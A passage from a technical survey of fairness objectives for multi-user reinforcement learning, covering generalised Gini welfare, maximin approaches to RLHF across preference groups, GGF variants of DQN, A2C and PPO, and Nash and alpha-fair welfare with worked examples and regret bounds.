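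The weights do not depend on the size of the gap between users. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one unit of return for the worse-off user counts as much as 1.5 units for the better-off user, whether their returns are 1 and 100 or 50 and 51. Treating the first case as more urgent requires a function that depends on each user's level of return, such as Parfit's or the product of returns that the next section discusses. The weights also mean little unless a unit of return is comparable across users, which that section covers.

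### Users with different entitlements

The generalised Gini function treats all users as equals, but a network operator may have promised faster service to customers who pay more. Yu and colleagues add an *importance weight* pᵢ for each user, so that an important user counts several times. The importance weights add up to 1.

Their example has three users, with importance weights of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and rank weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The importance weights can be treated as six equal places, four for user 1 and one each for users 2 and 3. Splitting each rank weight between two places gives 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, from the lowest return to the highest. If the users' returns are (10, 5, 15), user 2 has the lowest and takes the first place, with weight 1/4. User 1 takes the next four places, with a combined weight of 2/3, and user 3 takes the last, with weight 1/12. The score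 is the weighted sum of the returns, 5/4 + 20/3 + 15/12, or about 9.17.

This variant relaxes impartiality. Swapping the outcomes of users 2 and 3, who are equally important, leaves the score at 9.17, but swapping those of users 1 and 2 lowers it to 6.25 because the more important user is now the worst-off. Yu and colleagues present the function as still satisfying the Pigou-Dalton principle. It does so between users of equal importance, but can fail when their importance differs. For example, moving one unit from user 1 to user 2 in the original outcome gives (9, 6, 15), which is more equal but lowers the score from 9.17 to 8.75.

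The simulations used importance weights either to favour one user or to offset a user's disadvantage. In the data centre, one computer had an importance of 1/4 and the other 15 had 1/20 each, as if the first belonged to a premium customer. Bandwidth was still more equal among the 15 ordinary computers than under standard training, but their lowest and highest bandwidths were below those under both standard training and the unmodified function. In a conservation problem, the two "users" were sea otters and the abalone they eat. Abalone naturally reach much higher densities, so raising the otters' importance from 0.1 to 0.9 made the two populations more equal.

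Importance weights may not lead to different outcomes for users affected by the same actions. In a traffic simulation, cars from the north and south had different weights but similar waits because each green light served both directions.

### Groups of people who train a language model

Researchers have also applied maximin to language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Here the users are groups of people with different preferences, and the usual method combines their preferences into one reward model.

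In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that merging groups' preferences averages them in proportion to how much feedback each group gives. They also proved that a group suffers a minimum loss compared with a model trained for it alone, and that this minimum grows as the group's share shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. In a test with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The model trained on the merged preferences wrote very positive reviews but did not favour concise ones.

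Their remedy is to learn a separate reward model rᵤ for each group u and train the language model on the maximin objective:

maximise minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula compares reward levels between groups, but people's choices reveal only differences in reward within a group. In the statistical model that Chakraborty and colleagues use, the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for one group would fit its choices equally well, but could change which group counts as worst-off. The objective therefore depends on a convention for where each group's reward scale starts.

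Small groups pose a more practical problem because they provide few comparisons from which to learn their preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under the maximin method, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%. Below that, the method prioritised the right people but estimated their preferences poorly. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups share, and each group's own data only to weight those features. It raised the win rate by up to 20% over the original maximin method, though this advantage depends on the groups having something in common.

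Two studies from 2026 suggest that the strict minimum may not be the best training signal. *APPA* (2026) warns that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves, because each step ignores the other groups' rewards. It instead gives each group more weight when that group has been doing badly, and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are almost equal. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, kept the groups' preferences separate while learning the rewards. In a controlled test without noise, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Much of the harm to the worst-served group in that test thus came from averaging the preferences, which happens before the choice between maximizing the total reward and maximizing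 the minimum.

Developers can also prioritise the worst-off users earlier, when they decide whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to allocate a fixed number of comparisons under a welfare function that has weights for putting chosen groups first and a parameter for how strongly to favour whoever the data serve worst. If the parameter is extreme enough, the best allocation is the maximin one whatever the weights are, so a developer who wants to protect a particular minority can't also push the priority for the worst-off to its limit.

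## Training deep networks on the generalised Gini objective

Training with the generalised Gini function (GGF) means finding the policy π that maximises G(J(π)), the rank-weighted sum of the users' expected returns. Because the weights depend on the users' ranks, no single reward added up over time gives this score, so the standard training methods need changes. Siddique and colleagues worked out those changes for deep networks in 2020. Earlier researchers had solved two simpler versions of the problem, one where the designer knows exactly how the system responds to every action and one where the controller has to learn but the system has no states.

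### When the designer knows the model

If the designer knows all the rewards and transition probabilities, the problem becomes a *linear program*: maximise a linear expression subject to linear conditions. Standard software solves such programs quickly. The unknowns are the discounted visit frequencies μ(s, a) from the first section. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, write the conditions on them as μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

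Σₐ μ(s, a) = d(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ μ(s′, a) p(s | s′, a)

Here d(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and p(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a. The equation means that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from other states. Any frequencies that meet the conditions correspond to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

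Such a policy is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state and never change. A policy with a memory of past events also has visit frequencies, and they meet the same conditions. Converting them with the formula gives a stationary policy with the same frequencies, so every user has the same expected return and the score is the same. Memory therefore can't raise the score as long as the designer averages the returns before applying the function. (If the function scores each run separately, memory can help, as a later section explains.)

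The remaining difficulty is the sorting. As the previous section showed, G is a positively weighted sum of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, where Lₖ is the sum of the k lowest returns. Ogryczak and Śliwiński showed in 2003 how to calculate these sums without sorting:

Lₖ = maxₜ [ kt − Σᵢ max(0, t − uᵢ) ]

For returns of (4, 3), the best threshold for k = 1 is t = 3, which gives 3. For k = 2 it is t = 4, which gives 8 − 1 = 7. The linear program can choose the thresholds and the policy together:

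maximise Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(k tₖ − Σᵢ dᵢₖ), with wₙ₊₁ = 0

subject to dᵢₖ ≥ tₖ − uᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0, with uᵢ = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a), and to the conditions on μ. With 16 users this adds 272 variables, whereas there are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 users.

In *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) used linear programming for a closely related objective. The designer sets a reference level for each user or goal, and the program minimises a weighted average of the shortfalls, with weights that depend partly on rank. They tested it on navigation and inventory problems.

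Requiring a deterministic policy can lower the score, as the earlier coin-toss example showed, and makes the computation harder. Perny and colleagues add a binary variable for each state-action pair, and solvers for such mixed-integer programs can be very slow on large problems.

Their own aim was to help designers who have not settled on weights, so they look for *Lorenz-optimal* policies. A policy is Lorenz-optimal if no other policy has sums L₁, …, Lₙ that are all at least as large, with at least one larger. In one of their examples, the controller chooses between two actions ten times. This gives 1,024 Pareto-optimal return vectors, but only two, (511, 512) and (512, 511), are Lorenz-optimal. Other problems have exponentially many Lorenz-optimal vectors, so the method computes a smaller set that comes within a chosen percentage of all of them. In the running example, all four policies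 are Lorenz-optimal.

### Learning from trial and error without states

A linear program needs a model and at least one variable for every state and action, so it cannot be used for most problems that call for deep learning. The simplest problem in which a controller has to learn is the *multi-armed bandit*, which has no states. In each round, the controller picks one of several options and observes the result. In *Multi-objective Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) studied a version in which each option has a vector of random costs. They applied the generalised Gini function to the average costs over all rounds, with the largest weight on the highest cost.

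Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that scoring each round's costs and giving the scores to an ordinary bandit algorithm generally fails, even when the best policy always picks the same option. Suppose one option costs (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and another always costs (0.55, 0.55). The first is better over many rounds because its costs average (0.5, 0.5). But with weights of 0.6 on the larger cost and 0.4 on the smaller, the first option scores 0.6 in every round and the second scores 0.55, so an algorithm that minimises the score per round settles on the second.

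Their algorithm instead keeps a running average of each option's costs and a probability of choosing each option. After every round, it calculates how the function, applied to the estimated average costs, would change with each probability, then shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers it. No probability may fall below a floor, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Without the floor, an option with unusually high costs in its first few trials might never be chosen again, and its estimates would stay wrong.

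With high probability, the gap between the algorithm's score and the best possible score also shrinks at about that rate, so halving the gap takes roughly four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate. In a battery simulation with 12 objectives covering charge, temperature and ageing, the algorithm learned a random mixture of control strategies that did much better than any single strategy. Another method, which solved a linear program in every round, also did well. On random test problems with 20 options, that method did better for about the first 5,000 rounds but needed far more computation.

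### Why Bellman's principle fails

In a bandit problem, a choice does not affect later options. When the system has states, most training methods rely on Bellman's principle, under which the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whatever state the controller has reached. Ogryczak and colleagues showed that the principle fails for their objective, and it also fails for the generalised Gini function.

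In one example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, rewards are not discounted, and a run lasts two steps. The first step gives rewards of (4, 0) whatever the controller does. At the second, the controller chooses between Up, which gives (0, 3), and Down, which gives (1.5, 1.5).

| Choice | Returns from the start | Score | Returns from the second step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (4, 3) | 3.4 | (0, 3) | 1.2 |
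| Down | (5.5, 1.5) | 3.1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |

Up is better when rewards are counted from the start, but Down is better when they are counted only from the second step. Under the utilitarian objective, the 4 units that user 1 already has would cancel out of the comparison. Under the generalised Gini objective, they put user 1 ahead, so all 3 units from Up go to the user who is behind. A controller that counts only from the second step leaves out those 4 units and chooses Down, which splits the benefit equally.

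The best policy also depends on where runs start. Suppose half of them start at the first step and half start at the second. Always choosing Up gives expected returns of (2, 3) and a score of 2.4, and always choosing Down gives (3.5, 1.5) and a score of 2.3. The best policy chooses Up with probability 2/3, which gives (2.5, 2.5) and a score of 2.5. A deterministic policy would score lower even if it could use each run's starting point. Choosing Up in the longer runs and Down in the shorter ones is best for each kind of run separately, but it gives (2.75, 2.25) overall and a score of 2.45.

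The best policy often depends less on the starting state when the objective uses long-run averages. If each policy eventually settles into the same pattern whatever the starting state, its averages don't depend on that state, and neither does the choice of best policy.

### GGF-DQN

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. The first is the deep Q-network (DQN). The modified version, GGF-DQN, works as follows:

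1. For each action a in state s, the network estimates a vector Q(s, a) with one future return per user. With five actions and two users it has ten outputs instead of five.
2. After each step, the program stores the state, the action, the reward vector r and the next state s′.
3. During training, the program takes a stored step and calculates r + γQ(s′, a′) for every action a′ available in s′. It scores each of these vectors with G and calls the action with the highest score a*.
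4. It then adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γQ(s′, a*), user by user.
5. When the controller has to act in state s, it takes the action for which G(Q(s, a)) is highest, a rule that Yu and colleagues state explicitly.

In the two-step example, a perfectly trained network estimates (0, 3) for Up and (1.5, 1.5) for Down at the second step. The rule for acting scores them 1.2 and 1.5 and picks Down. The run ends with (5.5, 1.5) and a score of 3.1, whereas Up would have given (4, 3) and a score of 3.4. More training can't correct this, because the estimates are already right. Q contains only future rewards, so the score leaves out the 4 units that user 1 has already received.

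The third step does include the latest reward, which causes an inconsistency. When the program updates its estimate for the first state, it compares (4, 0) + (0, 3) with (4, 0) + (1.5, 1.5), selects Up and records returns of (4, 3). The controller then selects Down, so the users never receive those returns. If there were a step with no reward in between, the latest reward would be (0, 0), and the program would select Down in training too.

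Yu and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of GGF-DQN. It learns only deterministic policies, and it picks the best action for each possible next state separately. Picking actions this way amounts to maximising the average of the scores over next states instead of the score of the averages. Since G is concave, the average of the scores is never larger than the score of the averages and may approximate it poorly.

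They propose two changes. The first adds the rewards each user has accumulated so far to the network's input, so that the controller can correct past inequities. But their rule for acting still scores only Q. In the example, the network would receive the 4 units as an input and the controller would still choose Down. It would choose Up if it added (4, 0) to each estimate before scoring. The second change lets the controller randomise. At every step, it solves a small linear program to find the mixture of actions with the highest score.

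In the species simulation, each change nearly always raised the average density, the lower density and the fairness score, and lowered the coefficient of variation. Part of the gain probably has nothing to do with fairness, because the changed networks had a higher average density than an ordinary deep Q-network, even though that network maximises average density. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the controller observing the state only partially. The accumulated rewards may therefore help simply because they carry some of the missing information.

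### Weighting each user's gradient by rank

The other two algorithms are *policy gradient* methods. Their network outputs the probability of each action directly, and training changes the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest, the gradient. For a single user i, the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

∇Jᵢ(θ) = E[ Aᵢ(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ]

The *advantage* Aᵢ(s, a) is how much more reward user i can expect if the policy takes action a in state s than the user would get on average from that state under the policy. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. Actions with a positive advantage therefore become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

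As long as no two users have equal returns, a small enough change in θ leaves their order unchanged. Near the current policy, G is then an ordinary weighted sum. If vᵢ is the weight that belongs to user i's current rank,

∇G(J(θ)) = Σᵢ vᵢ ∇Jᵢ(θ) = E[ (Σᵢ vᵢ Aᵢ(s, a)) ∇log π(a | s) ]

Training works as it would with a fixed weighted total, except that each user's weight changes whenever their rank does. An engineer who adjusts weights by hand after seeing which district has fallen behind does something similar, but much less often.

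Suppose the controller in the two-step example starts by choosing Up and Down with equal probability. The expected returns from the start are (4.75, 2.25), so user 2 has the weight 0.6. Compared with the average at the second step, Up gives 0.75 units less to user 1 and 0.75 units more to user 2. The weighted advantage of Up is therefore 0.4 × (−0.75) + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.15, and training makes Up more likely. Because user 2 remains behind throughout, the probability of Up keeps rising until the controller always chooses it. The method finds the right answer because it ranks users by their returns over the whole run. Ranking them by their future returns at the second step, which are (0.75, 2.25), would give user 1 the larger weight and make the weighted advantage of Up −0.15.

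The generalised Gini objective has a kink where two users are tied, so it has no single gradient there. In the version where half of the runs start at the second step, the gradient pushes the policy towards Up when the probability of Up is below 2/3 and towards Down when it is above. The probability therefore hovers around 2/3 during training, and the fluctuations shrink if the gradient steps get smaller.

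Siddique and colleagues built this gradient into two widely used algorithms, *advantage actor-critic* (A2C) and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). Both train a second network, the critic, to predict future returns, and use its predictions to estimate advantages. In GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO, the critic predicts one return per user, and the algorithm weights the users by rank. PPO also limits how far an update can benefit from changing the probability of an action, which makes training more stable. Both algorithms already learn randomised policies, and existing A2C or PPO code needs few changes.

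The policy gradient methods need more experience than the Q-network variants. In the species simulation, Yu and colleagues trained them on 600,000 interactions, while the plot for the Q-network variants covers only 60,000.

### Discounted training for long-run averages

Learning with discounted rewards is generally easier than learning with the long-run average reward, even when the average is the real goal. Siddique and colleagues prove a bound on how much a designer loses by training on discounted rewards instead.

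Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as an average reward, since a constant reward of 1 per step then gives 1. For a fixed policy, the rescaled return differs from the long-run average only because rewards may be unusually high or low before the system settles. The difference is at most (1 − γ)B for every user, where B depends on the size of the rewards and how slowly the system settles.

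Let π_γ be the best policy for discounted rewards and π* the best for average rewards. Because the weights add up to 1, G changes by no more than the largest change in any user's return. Measuring π_γ by its averages instead of its rescaled discounted returns therefore costs at most (1 − γ)B. On the discounted measure, π_γ scores at least as well as π*. Measuring π* by its averages changes its score by at most another (1 − γ)B. Together these steps give

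G(averages under π_γ) ≥ G(averages under π*) − 2(1 − γ)B

If B is 10, the loss is at most 0.2 per step with γ = 0.99 and at most 0.02 with γ = 0.999. The result also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, where it was new.

The published constant needs correcting because it depends on the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of a matrix that describes how each policy settles, while the proof requires the norm of that matrix, which can be larger. With the correction, the loss still shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ once γ is close enough to 1. B is very large for a system that settles slowly, such as a junction where a jam takes hours to clear, so the bound is of little use there. The bound also applies only to a policy that is exactly optimal for discounted rewards.

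### Results in simulation

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulations in 2020.

| Simulation | Users | What the controller chooses | What each user's reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | 2 species | One of five measures, such as protecting otters from poachers or doing nothing | Population density |
| Traffic lights | 4 directions at one junction | Which of four sets of lanes gets a green light | Waiting time |
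| Data centre | 16 computers | Bandwidth for each computer | Bandwidth, with a penalty for queues |

A deep Q-network needs a finite list of actions, so only A2C and PPO suit the data centre, where bandwidth varies continuously. The experiments mainly compared the ordinary and modified versions of each algorithm over 20 or 50 training runs with different random seeds. In most experiments the weights halved at each rank. Some used weights that fell by a factor of ten per rank, which gives the worst-off user about 90% of the total weight and comes close to leximin.

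Siddique and colleagues concluded that the experiments supported their method, but published the results as plots, without tables of the coefficient of variation, the minimum or the total. Yu and colleagues repeated the three simulations in 2023 with ten seeds. In the species problem, the modified versions of all three algorithms scored higher than the ordinary ones on a fairness function that favoured the otters. In the data centre, bandwidth was more equal under GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO than under A2C and PPO. The coefficient of variation there was about 0.12 or less under every method, including ordinary training, so this was not a hard test.

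Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, using the 2020 algorithms as baselines for a method that adjusts a policy after training. In species conservation, with 20 seeds, the GGF versions again had a lower coefficient of variation and a higher minimum than the ordinary versions. The paper also includes a harvesting simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, where each of four kinds of crop counts as a user. The table gives averages over evaluation runs from five seeds.

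| Algorithm | Total | Coefficient of variation | Lowest crop return | Highest crop return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.9997 | 0.01 | 700 |
| GGF-PPO | 483 | 0.278 | 52.12 | 203 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.9995 | 0.01 | 600 |
| GGF-A2C | 614 | 0.9996 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.946 | 0.09 | 506 |
| GGF-DQN | 619 | 0.873 | 0.05 | 559 |

The coefficient of variation here seems to run from 0 to 1, but with four users it would normally be about 1.73 when one of them has everything.

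Ordinary PPO harvested almost only one crop. GGF-PPO raised the lowest return from 0.01 to 52 but reduced the total by 31%. GGF-A2C, trained on the same objective, changed almost nothing, and GGF-DQN left the lowest return close to zero. Both fell short on the objective itself, rather than just balancing fairness and the total differently. With weights that halve at each rank, GGF-PPO's result scores about twice as high as GGF-A2C's.

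The likely reason is a lack of exploration. The program estimates the gradient from the controller's own runs. If the controller almost never harvests wheat, those runs contain hardly any information about how to harvest more of it, and a larger weight on wheat doesn't add any.

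## Balancing users by proportional gains

Maximin and the generalised Gini function depend on which user has less, so they make sense only if a unit of return means the same for every user. *Nash welfare* compares proportional gains instead. It is the product of the users' returns:

N(u) = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Nash welfare is the product of all users' returns. Doubling one user's return doubles the product, whoever the user is, and offsets halving another's. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n users, ranks policies in the same order. Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product in his theory of bargaining.

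In the running example, the four policies have geometric means of 3.46, 5, 5.29 and 4.5, so P3 maximizes Nash welfare. Moving from P2 to P3 multiplies user 2's return by 1.6 and user 1's by 0.7. Since 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, the product of their returns rises by 12%.

Nash welfare, the product of users' returns, satisfies efficiency, impartiality and the Pigou-Dalton principle as long as every return is positive. For example, a transfer that changes two users' returns from (10, 2) to (8, 4) raises the product from 20 to 32. If any user's return is zero, the product is zero regardless of what the others get.

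The logarithm of the product is log u₁ + … + log uₙ, so a small gain for user i raises it in proportion to 1/uᵢ. The same small gain therefore counts 100 times as much for a user with 1 as for a user with 100, but about the same for users with 50 and 51. The generalised Gini function uses the same weights in both cases.

Network engineers define *proportional fairness* without using a product. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition. An outcome x* is proportionally fair if, for every other reachable outcome x, the users' proportional changes add up to zero or less:

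Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*) / xᵢ* ≤ 0

P3 narrowly fails this test, because moving to P2 raises user 1's return by 43% and lowers user 2's by only 37.5%. The proportionally fair choice is to use P2 in one run out of six and P3 in the rest, which gives expected returns of (7.5, 3.75). From there, moving to P2 would raise user 1's return by a third and lower user 2's by a third. This mixture also has the highest product of any policy or mixture, 28.125 against 28 for P3. The two definitions always agree when the set of reachable returns is convex.

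### From the total to the minimum

Nash welfare belongs to a family of objectives that Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced in 2000 for sharing network capacity. In reinforcement learning, the *α-fair* objective is to maximise Σᵢ f(Jᵢ(π)), where

f(u) = u^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and f(u) = log u if α = 1

An extra unit for a user with return u counts in proportion to u^(−α). With α = 0, every unit counts the same and the objective is the total. With α = 1 it is Nash welfare. With α = 2, a unit counts four times as much for a user who has half as much, and as α grows without limit the objective approaches maximin. In the running example, the choice changes as follows:

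| α | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.15 | P1 |
| About 0.15 to 0.72 | P2 |
| About 0.72 to 6.5 | P3 |
| Above about 6.5 | P4 |

The *generalised p-means* rank policies in the same way but give a score that is easier to read:

Mₚ(u) = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

The p-mean equals the average return when p = 1, becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and becomes the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Setting p = 1 − α gives the same ranking as α-fairness, but the values differ. If two users have 5 units each, every p-mean is 5, whereas the α-fair score for α = 2 is −0.4. Cousins (2021) points out in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that the scale and even the units of α-fair sums vary widely with α, so an error of 0.1 means something different for each α.

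### Independence of units

The strongest argument for Nash welfare is that nobody has to decide how one user's units compare with another's. Suppose an engineer halves the unit used to measure user 2's benefit, which doubles all of user 2's returns. The policies now have returns of (12, 2), (10, 5), (7, 8) and (4.5, 9). Nothing has changed for either user, but most of the rules now select a different policy.

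| Rule | Original choice | Choice after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Total | P1 | P2 or P3 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | P2 | P3 |
| Maximin | P4 | P3 |
| Nash welfare | P3 | P3 |

Doubling one user's numbers doubles the product for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. No other member of the α-fair family has this property. For any other α, doubling user 2's numbers multiplies only user 2's term in the sum by a constant, which is equivalent to changing user 2's weight.

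Balancing proportional gains is useful when users' benefits have no natural common unit. In the species simulation, Yu and colleagues had to choose importance weights to offset the abalone's higher densities. Under Nash welfare, a 10% rise in either species' density counts the same.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any decreasing weights, changing the units of users' rewards can reverse which policy generalised Gini welfare picks. One of their examples has two policies with returns per step of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375). Maximin picks the first, but if the second user's rewards are multiplied by four, the returns become (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and it picks the second. Nash welfare picks the second policy in both cases.

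### Four axioms and one formula

Mandal and Gan build this argument into a theorem. They adapt earlier work by the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura and propose four axioms for any function that scores policies:

1. *Pareto optimality.* This is the efficiency condition: a policy that dominates another scores higher.
2. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.* The comparison between two policies depends only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.
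3. *Anonymity.* This is the impartiality condition under another name.
4. *Continuity.* If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two scores exactly the same as it does.

They prove that, if every state has at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only function that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies identically. Maximin fails the first two axioms, and the generalised Gini function with positive, decreasing weights fails only the second.

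An example with two users and the outcomes (9, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 9) shows why the axioms lead to a product. Moving from the first outcome to the second, or from the second to the third, divides user 1's return by 3 and multiplies user 2's by 3. By the second axiom, if one of these steps is an improvement, so is the other. Then (1, 9) would be better than (9, 1), which contradicts anonymity. For the same reason, neither step can make things worse, so all three outcomes, which have the same product of 9, must be equally good.

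None of the axioms is about inequality. Nash welfare favours balance because, for a fixed total, the product is largest when the returns are equal. But it also ranks (900, 0.01) and (3, 3) equally, since both products are 9, although user 2 gets almost nothing in the first. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject the second axiom, the one the theorem depends on most.

### A guaranteed share

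Nash welfare does give each user some protection. Mandal and Gan state that every user gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, provided that the maximin policy gives everybody something. Their proof establishes more than this. Adding n to both sides of the condition for proportional fairness gives

x₁/x₁* + x₂/x₂* + … + xₙ/xₙ* ≤ n

for every reachable outcome x. No term is negative, so none can exceed n. Each user therefore gets at least 1/n of the most they could get under any policy at all. In the running example, user 1 could get at most 12 and receives 7.5 under the best mixture, and user 2 could get at most 4.5 and receives 3.75.

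This guarantee requires randomised policies. If a controller had to choose between (100, 1) and (10, 10.1), it would pick the second for its higher product, and user 1 would get only a tenth of what was possible. Tossing a coin between them gives (55, 5.55) on average, which has a much higher product.

The guarantee is weak when there are many users, because a controller could match it by picking one of the n users at random in each run and serving that user as well as possible. Mandal and Gan also construct a case in which the bound against maximin is almost exact. One action gives every user a small reward δ, and another gives user 1 almost nothing and everyone else 1. The maximin policy always takes the first action, while the Nash policy takes the second about (n − 1)/n of the time. With ten users and δ = 0.01, switching from maximin to Nash lowers user 1's return per step from 0.01 to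 about 0.001 and raises everyone else's from 0.01 to about 0.9.

### Who is badly off

If users' rewards are in comparable units, Nash welfare discards information about who is badly off, because it ignores those units. Ju and colleagues describe two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose each turn is worth 1 to the first job's owner and 4 to the second's. Nash welfare gives them equal numbers of turns, for average returns of 0.5 and 2 per step. Maximin gives the first owner 80% of the turns, so both average 0.8 per step. Nash welfare would still split the turns equally if the second owner's reward per turn were 40 or 400.

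If the rewards are money for two similar households, the gap between 0.5 and 2 is a reason to give the first more turns. If one reward counts finished calculations and the other counts gigabytes sent, the gap doesn't justify equalising the two numbers. In Mandal and Gan's example, maximin changes its choice after the second user's rewards are multiplied by four. That is a defect if only the unit has changed, but the right response if the second user really is four times better off.

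The controller's purpose can determine whether balancing proportional gains is appropriate. Mandal and Gan mention vaccine distribution, where vulnerable people's needs should take priority, but a ratio does not measure how urgent a need is. Nash welfare also still involves some comparison between people, since it treats a 10% gain as equally important for everyone.

### Where zero is

The policy that maximises Nash welfare does not depend on the units of each user's return, but it does depend on where zero is set. Suppose user 2's district already receives 5 deliveries from another company. If the designer counts them, the policies have returns of (12, 6), (10, 7.5), (7, 9) and (4.5, 9.5), and P2 maximises Nash welfare instead of P3. Adding 10 units to both users' returns also changes the choice to P2. Under the generalised Gini function and maximin, the choice depends on the units, but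 adding the same constant to every user's return does not change it, which is an advantage over Nash welfare.

The problem is worse when the rewards are costs, such as waiting times. Cousins notes that nearly all welfare functions that satisfy the standard axioms need nonnegative inputs, and that there is generally no neutral way to turn losses into gains. One could subtract each wait from a maximum, but the choice of maximum can change which policy is preferred. Suppose one traffic policy makes two drivers wait 10 and 50 seconds, and another makes each wait 32 seconds. With a maximum of 60 seconds, the products of the gains are 500 and 784, which favours the equal waits. With a maximum of 600 seconds, they are 324,500 and 322,624, which favours the unequal waits. Cousins proposes minimising a function of the losses themselves, which he calls *malfare*, and shows that this is generally not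 equivalent to maximising a welfare function.

Nor would Nash welfare remove the need for a convention about where each group's reward scale starts when training language models.

### Learning by optimism

If the designer knows how the system responds to every action, finding the Nash policy is a concave optimisation problem. It has the same variables and conditions as the earlier linear program, but it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' returns. Mandal and Gan also give an algorithm for a controller that does not know the transition probabilities. It works for Nash welfare, maximin and the generalised Gini function, and before each run it does the following:

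1. It estimates the transition probabilities from earlier runs.
2. It draws up a range of probabilities around these estimates that almost certainly contains the true ones. The range is wide for actions the controller has seldom tried.
3. It searches this range for the most favourable case, meaning the combination of probabilities and policy with the highest score.
4. It uses that policy for the run and adds the results to its data.

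The optimism makes the controller explore. A policy that performs as well as the algorithm estimated loses little, and one that performs worse provides data about the actions whose value the algorithm overestimated.

*Regret* is the difference between the best possible score and the score of the policy the controller used while learning, added up over all runs. Mandal and Gan's bounds on regret depend on the numbers of users (n), steps per run (H), states (S), actions (A) and runs (T). The table leaves out logarithmic and constant factors. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no user's return can exceed H.

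| Objective | Upper bound on regret | Largest conceivable score | Bound divided by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | H²S√(AT) | H | HS√(AT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | H | HS√(AT) |
| Nash welfare (product) | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | Hⁿ | nHS√(AT) |

Mandal and Gan conclude that regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of users, and they prove a matching lower bound of about n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT). But most of this growth comes from how they measure the score, which is a product across users. With ten users and 100 steps, the product can reach 10²⁰, so even a tiny proportional error is huge in absolute terms. Dividing by the largest possible score leaves upper bounds that differ only by a factor of n.

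The lower bound does not show that fairness is hard to learn either. All users in the example used to prove it have identical rewards, so they agree on which policy is best. If the score were the geometric mean, the regret would be the same as for a single user.

Dividing by Hⁿ can make the Nash bound look better than it is. If one van serves ten districts and can make only one delivery per step, the returns add up to at most H, so their product is at most (H/10)¹⁰, a ten-billionth of H¹⁰. A regret that is small compared with H¹⁰ may be large compared with the van's best possible score.

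### Small returns and α-fair learning

Ju and colleagues avoid the huge products by adding up α-fair scores. Their algorithm is also optimistic, but its planning step is a convex problem with a finite number of variables. The main term of their regret bound is

C × H²nS√(AK)

where K is the number of runs. The average regret per run therefore shrinks roughly as one over the square root of K, the same rate as in the bandit problem. The bound grows in proportion to the number of users, not exponentially.

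The constant C is ε^(−α), where ε is a lower limit on every user's return. With ε = 0.1, C is 10 for Nash welfare and 100 for α = 2. Ju and colleagues say that C falls as α rises, but this is true only if ε is above 1. For maximin, C is 1/n, and the proof does not need a lower limit on returns.

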